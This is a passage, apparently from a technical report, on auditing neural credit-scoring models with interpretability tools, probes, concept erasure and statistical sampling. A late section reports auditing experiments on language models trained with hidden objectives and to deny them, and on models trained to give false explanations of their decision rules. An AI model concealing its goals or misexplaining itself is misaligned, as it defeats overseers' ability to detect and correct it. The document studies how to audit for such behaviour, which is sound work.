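Here h is the list of activations at the layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five, for example, the ranked words included "halfway", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

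Experiments with the lens also show that explained variance is a poor guide to which parts of a model's activations affect its answers. Shi and colleagues used a few lens directions to describe part of each concept's activations, and report that this part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the activations.

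The lens doesn't show how the model arrived at a concept. Its basic form also finds only concepts that match a single symbol in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. For a transformer trained on payments, it could at best return symbols such as an amount band or a fragment of a description. It seems more useful for a language model that labels transactions, as in Slope's system, because an auditor could see whether "loan" or "revenue" appeared before the model chose its label.

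There is little evidence from outside the laboratories. *JLence* rebuilds the lens from its published description and runs it on open Qwen and Gemma models on a Mac. Its numerical checks show that the code calculates the lens correctly, but they do not confirm what Anthropic concluded from it. Researchers have done more follow-up work on attribution graphs since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software available for open models. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, but Anthropic is one of them.

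### What a graph would add to one loan file

Suppose a lender draws a graph for a refused applicant, with the risk score as the output. The graph might show a path from several late deposits to a latent for irregular income, and then to higher risk. Like a latent found in a dictionary, the path would mainly help the lender choose what to test. Here, the lender could even out the deposits and rerun the model.

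A single graph of the refused application shows how the model reached a score of 590, but the applicant wants to know why she didn't get 620. The lender would need a second graph, for the same application with the deposits evened out, to see which paths changed. Neither graph could show that a feature had no effect on the score, because the feature might have acted through an error node or an attention pattern.

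The computing cost is manageable for a bank. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is roughly $600 and $11,500. One transcoder serves every applicant, but the lender would probably have to train another whenever it retrained the credit model. The lender also needs access to the model's internals, which a supplier that sells only scores may refuse.

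People's time is likely to cost more. For one short prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and cutting it to a more readable 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70. Someone still has to label and group those nodes and test the paths. A lender could afford that for a disputed case or a small sample of refusals, but it could hardly do so for every refusal letter.

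## Testing the claim that a protected characteristic is not used

A lender that tells a supervisor its model "does not use" ethnic origin could mean that origin is not an input, that the network does not represent it, that it does not affect decisions, or that all groups get the same outcomes. Each of these claims needs its own test, and a lender can pass one test and fail another.

### Four meanings of "not used"

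| Claim | What has to be true | How the next claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Not an input | The model receives no field for ethnic origin | The network infers origin from postcode and payments |
| Not represented | No decoder of a stated class reads origin from the activations better than guessing | Later layers use origin through a computation that those decoders cannot perform |
| No effect on decisions | The decision does not depend on origin, whether stated or inferred | The model deducts points for certain postcodes, whoever lives there, and most members of one group live there |
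| No unequal outcomes | Approval rates are the same for every group | – |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose a neuron's value h is 1 for half the applicants of one origin, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone else. The average is 0 in both groups, so a linear probe on this neuron can do no better than guess. But a later layer can compute |h| with two ReLUs and deduct 40 points whenever the result is 1, which it is for every applicant of that origin.

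*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) shows that the first claim can be true when the last is false. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and excluded sensitive attributes. With logistic regression, a simple model similar to a scorecard, the approval rate of a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group was still 0.67 times that of other applicants. A neural network predicted defaults better, with an AUC of 0.792 instead of 0.734, but the ratio fell to 0.58. Giving some applications more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011.

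Equal approval rates would not prove the third claim either. A model could deduct 20 points for one origin and still approve that group as often as others because its members have higher incomes. In legal terms, the third claim is roughly the absence of disparate treatment, while the fourth concerns disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer recognises.

### Paired applications

An examiner can test whether a protected characteristic affects decisions by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that characteristic. The examiner should calculate the average difference and also count the decisions that change in each direction, because if changing the characteristic helps 5% of applicants and hurts 5%, the average is zero.

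If origin is not an input, the examiner cannot change it directly and has to change something that signals it, such as a name. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real CVs, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four wordings.

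With short, simple prompts, the instructions worked. Interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in the four open models (versions of Gemma and Mistral). Karvonen and Marks then added a real employer's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, the difference in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points. The difference disappeared when they had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a difference appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

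A lender therefore has to run the paired test with its own prompts and application files, because it can't rely on a test of a simplified version of its system. It may also need to repeat the test when it changes its pass mark, since stricter selection alone made the difference reappear in the hiring study.

Removing names from a CV doesn't remove every signal of race. Karvonen and Marks also took anonymised CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. However, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college also signals prestige and region. A postcode likewise carries information about local unemployment and house prices, so a paired test that changes the postcode measures its total effect, and the examiner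 still has to find out how much of that effect comes from the model inferring the person's origin.

The best comparable evidence in lending is the paired test of loan applications by Arcuschin and colleagues, which did not edit the models' activations. Pairs are harder to construct for a model that reads payment histories, because there may be no name to swap. An examiner would have to rewrite many payments and decide which ones signal origin.

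### Training a probe and checking it

A probe tests whether the network represents the characteristic. The examiner needs activations from applicants whose origin is known, and fits a formula such as

p = σ(a · h + c)

Here h is an applicant's list of activations, a is a list of learned weights, c is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The examiner then measures the probe's AUC on other applicants, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A lender without data on origin would first have to collect some, perhaps from volunteers.

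A high AUC can have an uninteresting cause, so the examiner needs controls. One control is a classifier that uses the inputs without the network. Zhang and Ashley's word-based classifier did almost as well as their linear probes, which had AUCs of at least 0.998. Another control is to test arbitrary parts of the activations. In Zhang and Ashley's work, five randomly chosen latents gave average AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with about 0.99 for five selected ones, so the high scores depended on which latents they chose.

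Accidental correlations in the data can also mislead a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that distinguished human-written from AI-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the collection were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In a lender's data, applicants of one origin might mostly come through one broker, so a probe for origin might instead detect how that broker fills in forms.

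The examiner also has to allow for what credit risk itself reveals about origin. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that someone who knows only a yes-or-no outcome can predict group membership with an AUC of

½ + |π₁ − π₀| / 2

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two groups with that outcome. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other default, this gives 0.55. A probe that scores 0.55 on a credit model may therefore only be detecting risk. To find out whether the activations contain anything more about origin, the examiner should test the probe separately among people who defaulted and people who repaid.

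### Two mistakes in reading a probe

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the language model BERT. Probes detected a word's part of speech best in the earlier layers. But when that information was removed from one layer at a time, BERT's predictions worsened most at layer 11, near the end. An auditor relying on the probes would have looked for the effect in the wrong layers.

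Information can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. A linear probe fails on the neuron with values 1, −1 and 0, although origin can be read from it perfectly, and no linear decoder could get an R² above 0.5 in the two-feature example at the start. An examiner should therefore also train a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network. If that also fails, the finding applies only to the types of probe, the layers and the applicants tested.

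### Probes against sparse autoencoders

If the characteristic has a name and the examiner has labelled examples, a probe is usually better than searching a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no questions, mainly using the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the activations, plus probes that used only selected latents from published sparse autoencoders. For each question, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples.

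Adding the latent-based probes to the options made the average result slightly worse. These probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers had expected latents to help when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, but they found no meaningful gain in any of these conditions.

In one of their examples, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC on French translations was only 0.64, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A latent for religious donations could fail in the same way if a lender's customers describe payments in several languages.

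The comparison covers only concepts that someone has already named. If the examiner finds a possible new proxy in a dictionary, they can train a probe for it.

### Erasing what linear decoders can read

A lender that cannot show that a characteristic is absent can try to remove it. *Concept erasure* edits the activations so that decoders of a stated class can no longer read the characteristic. For linear decoders, a method called LEACE does this with an exact guarantee. Belrose and colleagues prove that these two statements are equivalent:

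- for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor of the characteristic has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess;
- the average activations are the same in every group.

The usual loss functions, such as squared error and the loss used in logistic regression, are convex. The proof works because a linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activations. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss on a group is at least as high as it would be if every member had the group's average activations. If the groups have the same average activations, everyone would then get the same prediction, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

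LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction.

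Belrose and colleagues tested the edit on short biographies, using BERT's activations to predict each person's profession. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict the person's gender no better than guessing, and accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap in how well the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations. A lender that retrains any layer after the edit therefore has to repeat its tests of the lending decisions.

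The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear decoders, and it holds exactly only on the data used to calculate the edit. He and colleagues measured both limits with photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image networks.

| Probe used after LEACE | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Images used to fit the edit and the probe | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear | New images | 0.538–0.554 |
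| Small neural network | New images | 0.863–0.903 |

A lender could report the first row truthfully, but the method produces that result by construction, and it is not evidence about new applicants. The last row shows that most of the information was still there. Credit networks are also nonlinear, so their later layers might be able to use it. LEACE would not change the neuron in the earlier example, because the two groups' averages are already equal.

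Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear decoder without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

### A side effect of erasure

Erasing origin can make a score depend on origin among borrowers with the same repayment outcome. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, and a linear score is 100 points lower for defaulters than for other borrowers in both groups. If borrowers with the same outcome score the same in both groups, group A's average is 10 points lower than group B's. After LEACE erases origin, the two averages must be equal. If the 100-point gap remains in both groups, members of group A must then score 10 points higher, on average, than members of group B with the same outcome.

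He et al. prove more generally that if the characteristic and the outcome are associated, no linear score can simultaneously satisfy LEACE's condition, remain informative about the outcome, and have the same average for both groups among people with the same outcome.

Another test applied LEACE to hospital X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After erasure, probes on the activations could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, so the activations revealed more than the diagnosis. Looking only at all patients together would have obscured this, because the probes' overall AUC was 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone. Erasure also reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

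He and colleagues then erased the attribute separately within each diagnosis. This restored the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the tube about as readable as before, at 0.767. A lender that wants equally creditworthy people to get equal scores should likewise erase the attribute separately within each repayment outcome. Subtracting each group's average is risky. In the X-ray data, a method of that kind made the tube easier for a nonlinear probe to read than with no edit at all, among patients with the same diagnosis.

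### Changing the characteristic inside the model

An internal edit can also show whether a model uses a characteristic. If removing the characteristic changes the model's output, and removing something arbitrary of the same size doesn't, the model was probably relying on it. Belrose and colleagues ran this test by removing information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the prediction error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions instead raised it only to 0.66.

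Karvonen and Marks used a similar edit in their hiring study. They took short, artificial descriptions of decisions, including hiring and credit decisions, in versions that differed in race or gender. The difference between the groups' average activations gave them a direction u for each characteristic. They then moved the activations v to the midpoint b between the two groups, at every layer and every position in the text:

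v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if activations average 3 units along u for one group and 1 unit for the other, the edit sets every activation to 2 units along u.

In realistic prompts, differences in interview rates had reached 11 points in the open models. The edit usually brought them below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models otherwise worked much as before. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings moved by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models.

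The edit also reduced the advantage of candidates from historically Black colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the race direction from other material. This suggests that race accounted for much of the colleges' effect, which the paired test alone could not show. An examiner could combine the two methods for postcodes by changing the postcode, measuring the shift in scores, and repeating the test with the direction for ethnic origin held at its midpoint. If the shift mostly disappears, the postcode was probably acting through inferred origin.

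This evidence comes from hiring and from models with public weights. Karvonen and Marks could test the commercial models from outside but not edit them. An earlier attempt they cite, by Nguyen and Tan, removed only about half of the racial bias and generalized poorly to differently worded prompts. Small remaining differences can also matter at scale. If a lender decides a million applications a year, half from each of two groups, a one-percentage-point difference in approval rates is about 5,000 decisions.

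### Removing latents without group labels

Probes, LEACE and the hiring edit all need examples labelled by group. A method called SHIFT doesn't, because people choose which latents to remove by looking at what each one responds to. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT on a deliberately extreme case. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found 67 latents that influenced the classifier, many of which responded to gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero.

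They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
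| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons make a useful comparison, because removing them did much less good even though the researchers had used gender labels to choose them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns such results into a score, the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

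(accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

Removing the latents achieves 86% of the possible improvement in accuracy on professions ((88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9)). Retraining afterwards helped here, but in the LEACE experiment it brought back much of the gender gap, so a lender can't predict the effect of retraining without a test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies a faster method that needs fewer latents to the same task.

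SHIFT is attractive to lenders that hold no data on ethnic origin, but choosing which latents to remove would be harder than it was with the biographies. A pronoun is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, but a latent for "sends money abroad every month" might both reveal origin and reflect a real expense that reduces what the applicant can repay. The reviewer has to decide whether the lender may use such a latent, and SHIFT provides no rule for deciding. It also can't remove anything the dictionary missed. To check the result, the lender would still need group labels for at least a test sample.

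### What a lender can certify

| Claim | Can a lender certify it? | What the certificate has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Not an input | Yes, from its records | Model version and the source of every input |
| Not represented | Only for a stated class of decoders | Layers, decoders, accuracy threshold and applicants tested |
| No effect on decisions | Only for the changes tested | Signals and internal directions changed, and applications used |
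| No unequal outcomes | Yes, as a measurement of past decisions | Groups, period, pass mark and margin of error |

The first certificate also has to cover what went into any input that another model produced, such as a bureau score.

For the second claim, LEACE supports an exact statement about what linear decoders can recover from the data used to fit it. Tests on new applicants can support an approximate version of that statement beyond the fitting data. No current method supports the unrestricted claim that a neural network does not represent ethnic origin.

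The claim that a model does not use a protected characteristic is easiest to certify when the characteristic is an input, as age sometimes is. The lender can rerun every stored application with a different age, adjusting related inputs such as length of credit history, and report exactly how many decisions change. If the model could infer the characteristic from other inputs, the lender can certify only that particular changes, such as swapping names or editing a known direction, had no effect above a stated size. The model may store the same information along another direction that nobody has tested.

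The fourth claim describes only the people who have already applied, so the lender has to measure again when the mix of applicants or the pass mark changes.

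## Judging the interpretability evidence in an audit report

By the time an assessor receives an audit report, the lender has usually chosen the tests, run them and decided which results to include. The assessor, who may be a supervisor's examiner or an outside auditor, has to decide which of the report's claims the evidence supports. This normally requires repeating some of the tests.

### The procedure

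| Step | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Write down each claim, its claim level and the pass rule before testing | A claim that shifts to fit the result, as when "does not use" becomes "does not represent" |
| Fix the model version, the applicants and, for internal claims, the decoder class | A result about last year's model or only about salaried customers; a linear probe's failure reported as absence |
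| Obtain the access the claim needs | An internal claim that rests on scores alone |
| Run the same test on something random | A test that almost anything would pass |
| Repeat with several random seeds | A result that depends on one lucky training run |
| Test on applicants nobody used to build the explanation | An explanation that fits only the cases it came from |
| Change the input or feature and measure the output | A feature that is present but unused |
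| Measure what the explanation leaves out | A cause that acts through the residual |
| Repeat after every model update | A finding that was true only of the old model |

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show why the pass rule should be set before the audit begins. They had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke, and they fixed their judging rules before the first run. They expected at most 10% of the problems it reported to fail their check, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable reports failed. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but below the threshold. Lowering the threshold after seeing the results would have removed most of the failures, and a lender could make that change in good faith.

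Using the same model version does not guarantee identical numbers. Bal promises exact reproduction of his results only within one software environment. In other environments, he accepts differences of one part in 10,000, and a difference of one in counts that depend on borderline cases. An assessor who reruns a lender's tests on other hardware should agree on a similar tolerance beforehand.

A random control needs enough random directions to make a lucky result unlikely. Suppose editing a supposed nationality direction changes more decisions than editing any of 19 random directions by the same amount. If the nationality direction were no different from the random ones, it would still come first of the 20 by luck one time in 20. With only three random directions, it would come first by luck one time in four.

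Some scores beat a random control but are still misleading because the test cases are too easy. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for the first layer of a network trained on chess games. The dictionary scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board, but only 0.01 once the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares. A latent for "no arrears" could look good for the same reason, since most applicants have none. The assessor should therefore test it on applicants with arrears. The assessor should also check which other concepts a latent matches. In a published dictionary for GPT-2, Bal found a few latents that were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

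Repeating runs with different seeds shows how large a difference between scores has to be to be meaningful. According to an audit that Shi and colleagues review, two scores from single runs need to differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 0.02, one dictionary has to outscore another by about 0.08.

The best way to measure the residual is to run the credit model on the reconstruction and count the decisions that change. Explained variance is a worse measure because a lender could raise it by describing directions that have little function in the model. Shi and colleagues report a case where the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no measurable function beyond the first position in the text, although a dictionary used 593 latents to describe it.

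### Access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- with black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and sees outputs;
- with white-box access, the auditor can also read and change the model's weights and activations;
- with "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run the same analyses through an interface but cannot copy the model;
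- with outside-the-box access, the auditor sees the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

Outside auditors of leading AI systems mostly had black-box access when Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough, because a finite number of queries can reveal failures but not rule them out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because the results of black-box testing are sure to match how the system behaves in practice.

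For credit models, the evidence an assessor needs depends on the claim. An assessor can check the reasons in a refusal letter with queries alone, but the queries must go to the stored model version and return the score. If the interface returns only "approved" or "refused", the assessor can't see a 20-point change in a score that stays below the pass mark. To check a claim about inferred nationality, the assessor also needs activations, and to check a claim about how the lender chose its training data, the assessor needs documents.

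Casper and colleagues warn that whoever supplies an explanation can make it misleading, so the assessor should choose the cases and run the tests instead of accepting the lender's worked examples.

Lenders may object that giving auditors access endangers their trade secrets, but Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. Auditors can write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or they can work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can also impose the kind of confidentiality terms that financial auditors already accept.

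### A worked audit

Suppose a lender uses a transformer to assess applicants from their bank transactions, and refuses 40,000 of them a year. The audit report says that the refusal letters give accurate reasons and that the model does not use nationality.

The assessor first restates "accurate" as an input claim. When the factor stated in a letter is changed to the value typical of applicants who just passed, the score must rise by at least 5 points. The assessor then draws 300 letters at random from the past quarter's refusals, all made by model version 3.2. If a letter cites irregular income, the assessor evens out the deposits, adjusts the balances to match and reruns the model.

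As a control, the assessor makes the same kind of change to a randomly chosen factor that the letter does not name. The score rises by 5 points or more in only 41 of the 300 cases, so a randomly chosen reason would usually fail the test.

Suppose no letter fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that 300 random letters all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

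p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. The *rule of three* gives almost the same answer without a calculator: with no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. For this lender, a rate of 1% would still mean 400 letters a year with a false reason.

Now suppose six letters fail, which is 2% of the sample. Liu and Yang use the *Wilson interval* for proportions like this one:

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

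Here q is the observed share of failures, n is the number of letters, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With q = 0.02 and n = 300, the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, or about 370 to 1,700 letters a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on a limit that the supervisor should set in advance. If the limit is 2%, a sample of 300 can include at most one failure, because one failure gives an upper bound of 1.6% and two give 2.1%. Whatever the limit, the lender has to correct the letters that failed and find out what they have in common.

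The calculation assumes that the 300 tests are independent. If the assessor instead tests three reasons in each of 100 letters, the reasons in one letter may tend to fail together. Liu and Yang correct for this with an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tests per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 3 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 300 tests count as 150, and the upper bound with no failures doubles to 2%.

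An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group. If 30 of the 300 applicants are self-employed and none of their letters fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for self-employed applicants is still almost 10%. An assessor who is worried about this group should draw a separate sample of their letters.

So far the test has shown that the stated factors lowered the scores. To find out whether they were the *main* reasons, the assessor changes the other factors on the lender's list, one at a time and in pairs. Twenty-two letters, or 7.3% of the sample (interval 4.9% to 10.9%), left out a factor that mattered more than one of those they named.

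For nationality, the lender reports that a linear probe had an AUC of 0.52 and that a search through a dictionary of 32,768 latents found nothing. The assessor trains a small neural network as a probe, using activations from applicants who volunteered their nationality. This probe reaches an AUC of 0.78 on other volunteers, well above what repayment outcomes alone would allow. The lender's network therefore represents nationality in a form the linear probe could not detect.

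The assessor tests whether this affects decisions by taking 2,000 applications and replacing the domestic payment descriptions and transfer destinations with ones typical of customers from another country. The amounts and dates stay the same. The swap turns 39 approvals into refusals and 7 refusals into approvals. Replacing the same descriptions with other domestic ones turns 5 approvals into refusals and 4 refusals into approvals.

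The model thus reacts to signals of nationality, either because it infers nationality or because it has learned something about particular shops and banks. The assessor can reject the lender's claim that the model ignores nationality without determining which explanation is right.

| Sentence in the lender's report | What the assessor found | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| "Our letters give accurate reasons." | No failures in 300 | "In a random sample of 300 refusals by version 3.2, correcting the stated factor always raised the score by at least 5 points. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of letters fail this test." |
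| "Our letters give the main reasons." | A more important factor was missing from 22 of 300 | Nothing, until the lender changes how it picks reasons |
| "Nationality is not an input." | The records confirm it | The whole sentence |
| "The model does not represent nationality." | A nonlinear probe read it | "A linear probe could not read nationality at the layer we tested." |
| "We found no nationality latent." | True, but nobody knows how often the search would find one | "We searched one dictionary and found none", as a record of work done |
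| "The model ignores nationality." | Swapped signals changed 46 decisions, against 9 in the control | Nothing |

If the lender releases version 3.3 the next quarter, the claims that held up in the audit still describe version 3.2. Rerunning the same 300 applications on the new model is a quick first check. But version 3.3 will refuse different people, so the assessor also needs a new sample of applications.

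### Finding what nobody asked about

The assessor in this example knew to ask about nationality, but a model may also depend on something nobody has thought of. To study whether auditors can find such things, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to identify it.

In the best-known experiment, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective (recounted in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. This suggests that fuller access helps, but four teams is a small sample, and the result doesn't separate the value of reading activations from that of reading the training data.

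People cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests, and was trained not to confess it. The agent could chat with a model and used one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

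With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many openings for the tested model to continue, and needed no access to the tested model's internals. Tools that use activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the average by almost four percentage points.

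Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. They helped with one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but two black-box tools succeeded in 15. With another model, the latents correctly pointed to programming contests, but the agent didn't recognise the clue and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to lending. It trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no from ten named fields, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table gives the results for models that had not learned to explain themselves. The last column scores how well the agent named the fields in the rule, out of 100.

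| Information besides the ten decisions | Correct predictions | Naming the right fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 78.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2 |

Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input, so they are the closest of these tools to rerunning the model on changed data. Relevance patching improved predictions by about 10 percentage points when the agent saw only three decisions, but the improvement shrank when the agent saw more decisions. An assessor who can rerun thousands of altered applications may therefore gain little from relevance patching.

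In the same experiment, an agent that read the models' explanations predicted 81.8% of their decisions when the models had learned to state their true rule, and 73.1% when they had learned to state a false one. With the false explanations, the agent predicted slightly fewer decisions than an agent that saw no explanations.

Hidden behaviours that researchers train into a model may differ from those that arise on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models' responses to mostly ordinary user prompts. They edited each prompt to see what caused the behaviour, then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change it. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the predictions. Their outputs often described both the edited concept and the behaviour, but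 almost never a causal link between them. The researchers excluded tools that change activations because those could come close to running the experiment itself, which is the obvious choice for an assessor who has the model.

Queries alone worked well on the stroke models, which, like credit models, compute a risk from named inputs. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a subgroup whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a purpose-written script found all 24 flaws. For two neural networks without planted flaws, giving GPT-6 Astra the weights barely improved its description of the model (R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without).

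However, the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so this result is only weak evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra can find other kinds. GPT-6 Astra also listed an average of 17 problems for each model without a planted flaw. An assessor who uses a language model this way should treat the problems it lists as suspicions and check each one by rerunning the credit model.

Planting flaws is still the best way to find out what an audit would miss. Someone can give a copy of the lender's model a hidden dependency, such as a penalty for payments to one kind of shop, and see whether the auditor finds it without being told what to look for. The copy must otherwise resemble the original. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The models whose abilities improved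 most also showed the largest gains in how well one interpretability tool recovered their hidden rules. The paper also planted biases about race, age and gender in medical models, including a bias towards giving Asian patients lower doses. The auditor's success again depended partly on how well the training had preserved the model's normal behaviour.

The detection rate determines how much a clean result is worth. If an auditor thinks beforehand that a model has a hidden dependency with probability p, and the audit finds such dependencies at a rate d and raises no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

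p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

An assessor might start with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the audit detects 58% of such behaviours, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, finding nothing lowers the probability to 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 8%. The assessor can't make this calculation if a lender reports "we found no such feature" without a detection rate.

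### Verdicts on common claims

To support the claim "The model is fully explained", the lender would have to show that nothing left out of the explanation matters, which takes more than a successful search. Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but there may be a limit to how much they can explain. Shi and colleagues cite a fitted curve for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, on which the unexplained share of the variance levels off at about 19%, however large the dictionary. That figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone tested, and a different method might do better. But Greenspan and colleagues still treat limiting the effect of what an explanation discards as a research goal, and Bal notes that no current method gives a certified, complete account of a model's computation.

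| Claim in an audit report | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Nationality is not an input." | Supportable | Records of every input to the named model version, including what went into scores from other models |
| "This factor lowered this applicant's score." | Supportable | A rerun with the factor changed to a stated value |
| "Our letters give accurate reasons." | Supportable within stated limits | A random sample, a pass rule fixed beforehand, and the upper bound on the failure rate |
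| "These were the principal reasons." | Supportable within stated limits | A stated comparison group, and reruns that change the unnamed factors singly and in pairs |
| "The network represents irregular income." | Supportable within stated limits | A probe that beats its controls on new applicants, with the layer and decoder class named |
| "The model refused her because it detected irregular income." | Supportable within stated limits | An edit to that feature that changes her score more than random edits of the same size |
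| "Nationality does not affect decisions." | Supportable within stated limits | Paired applications and internal edits, with the largest effect they could have missed |
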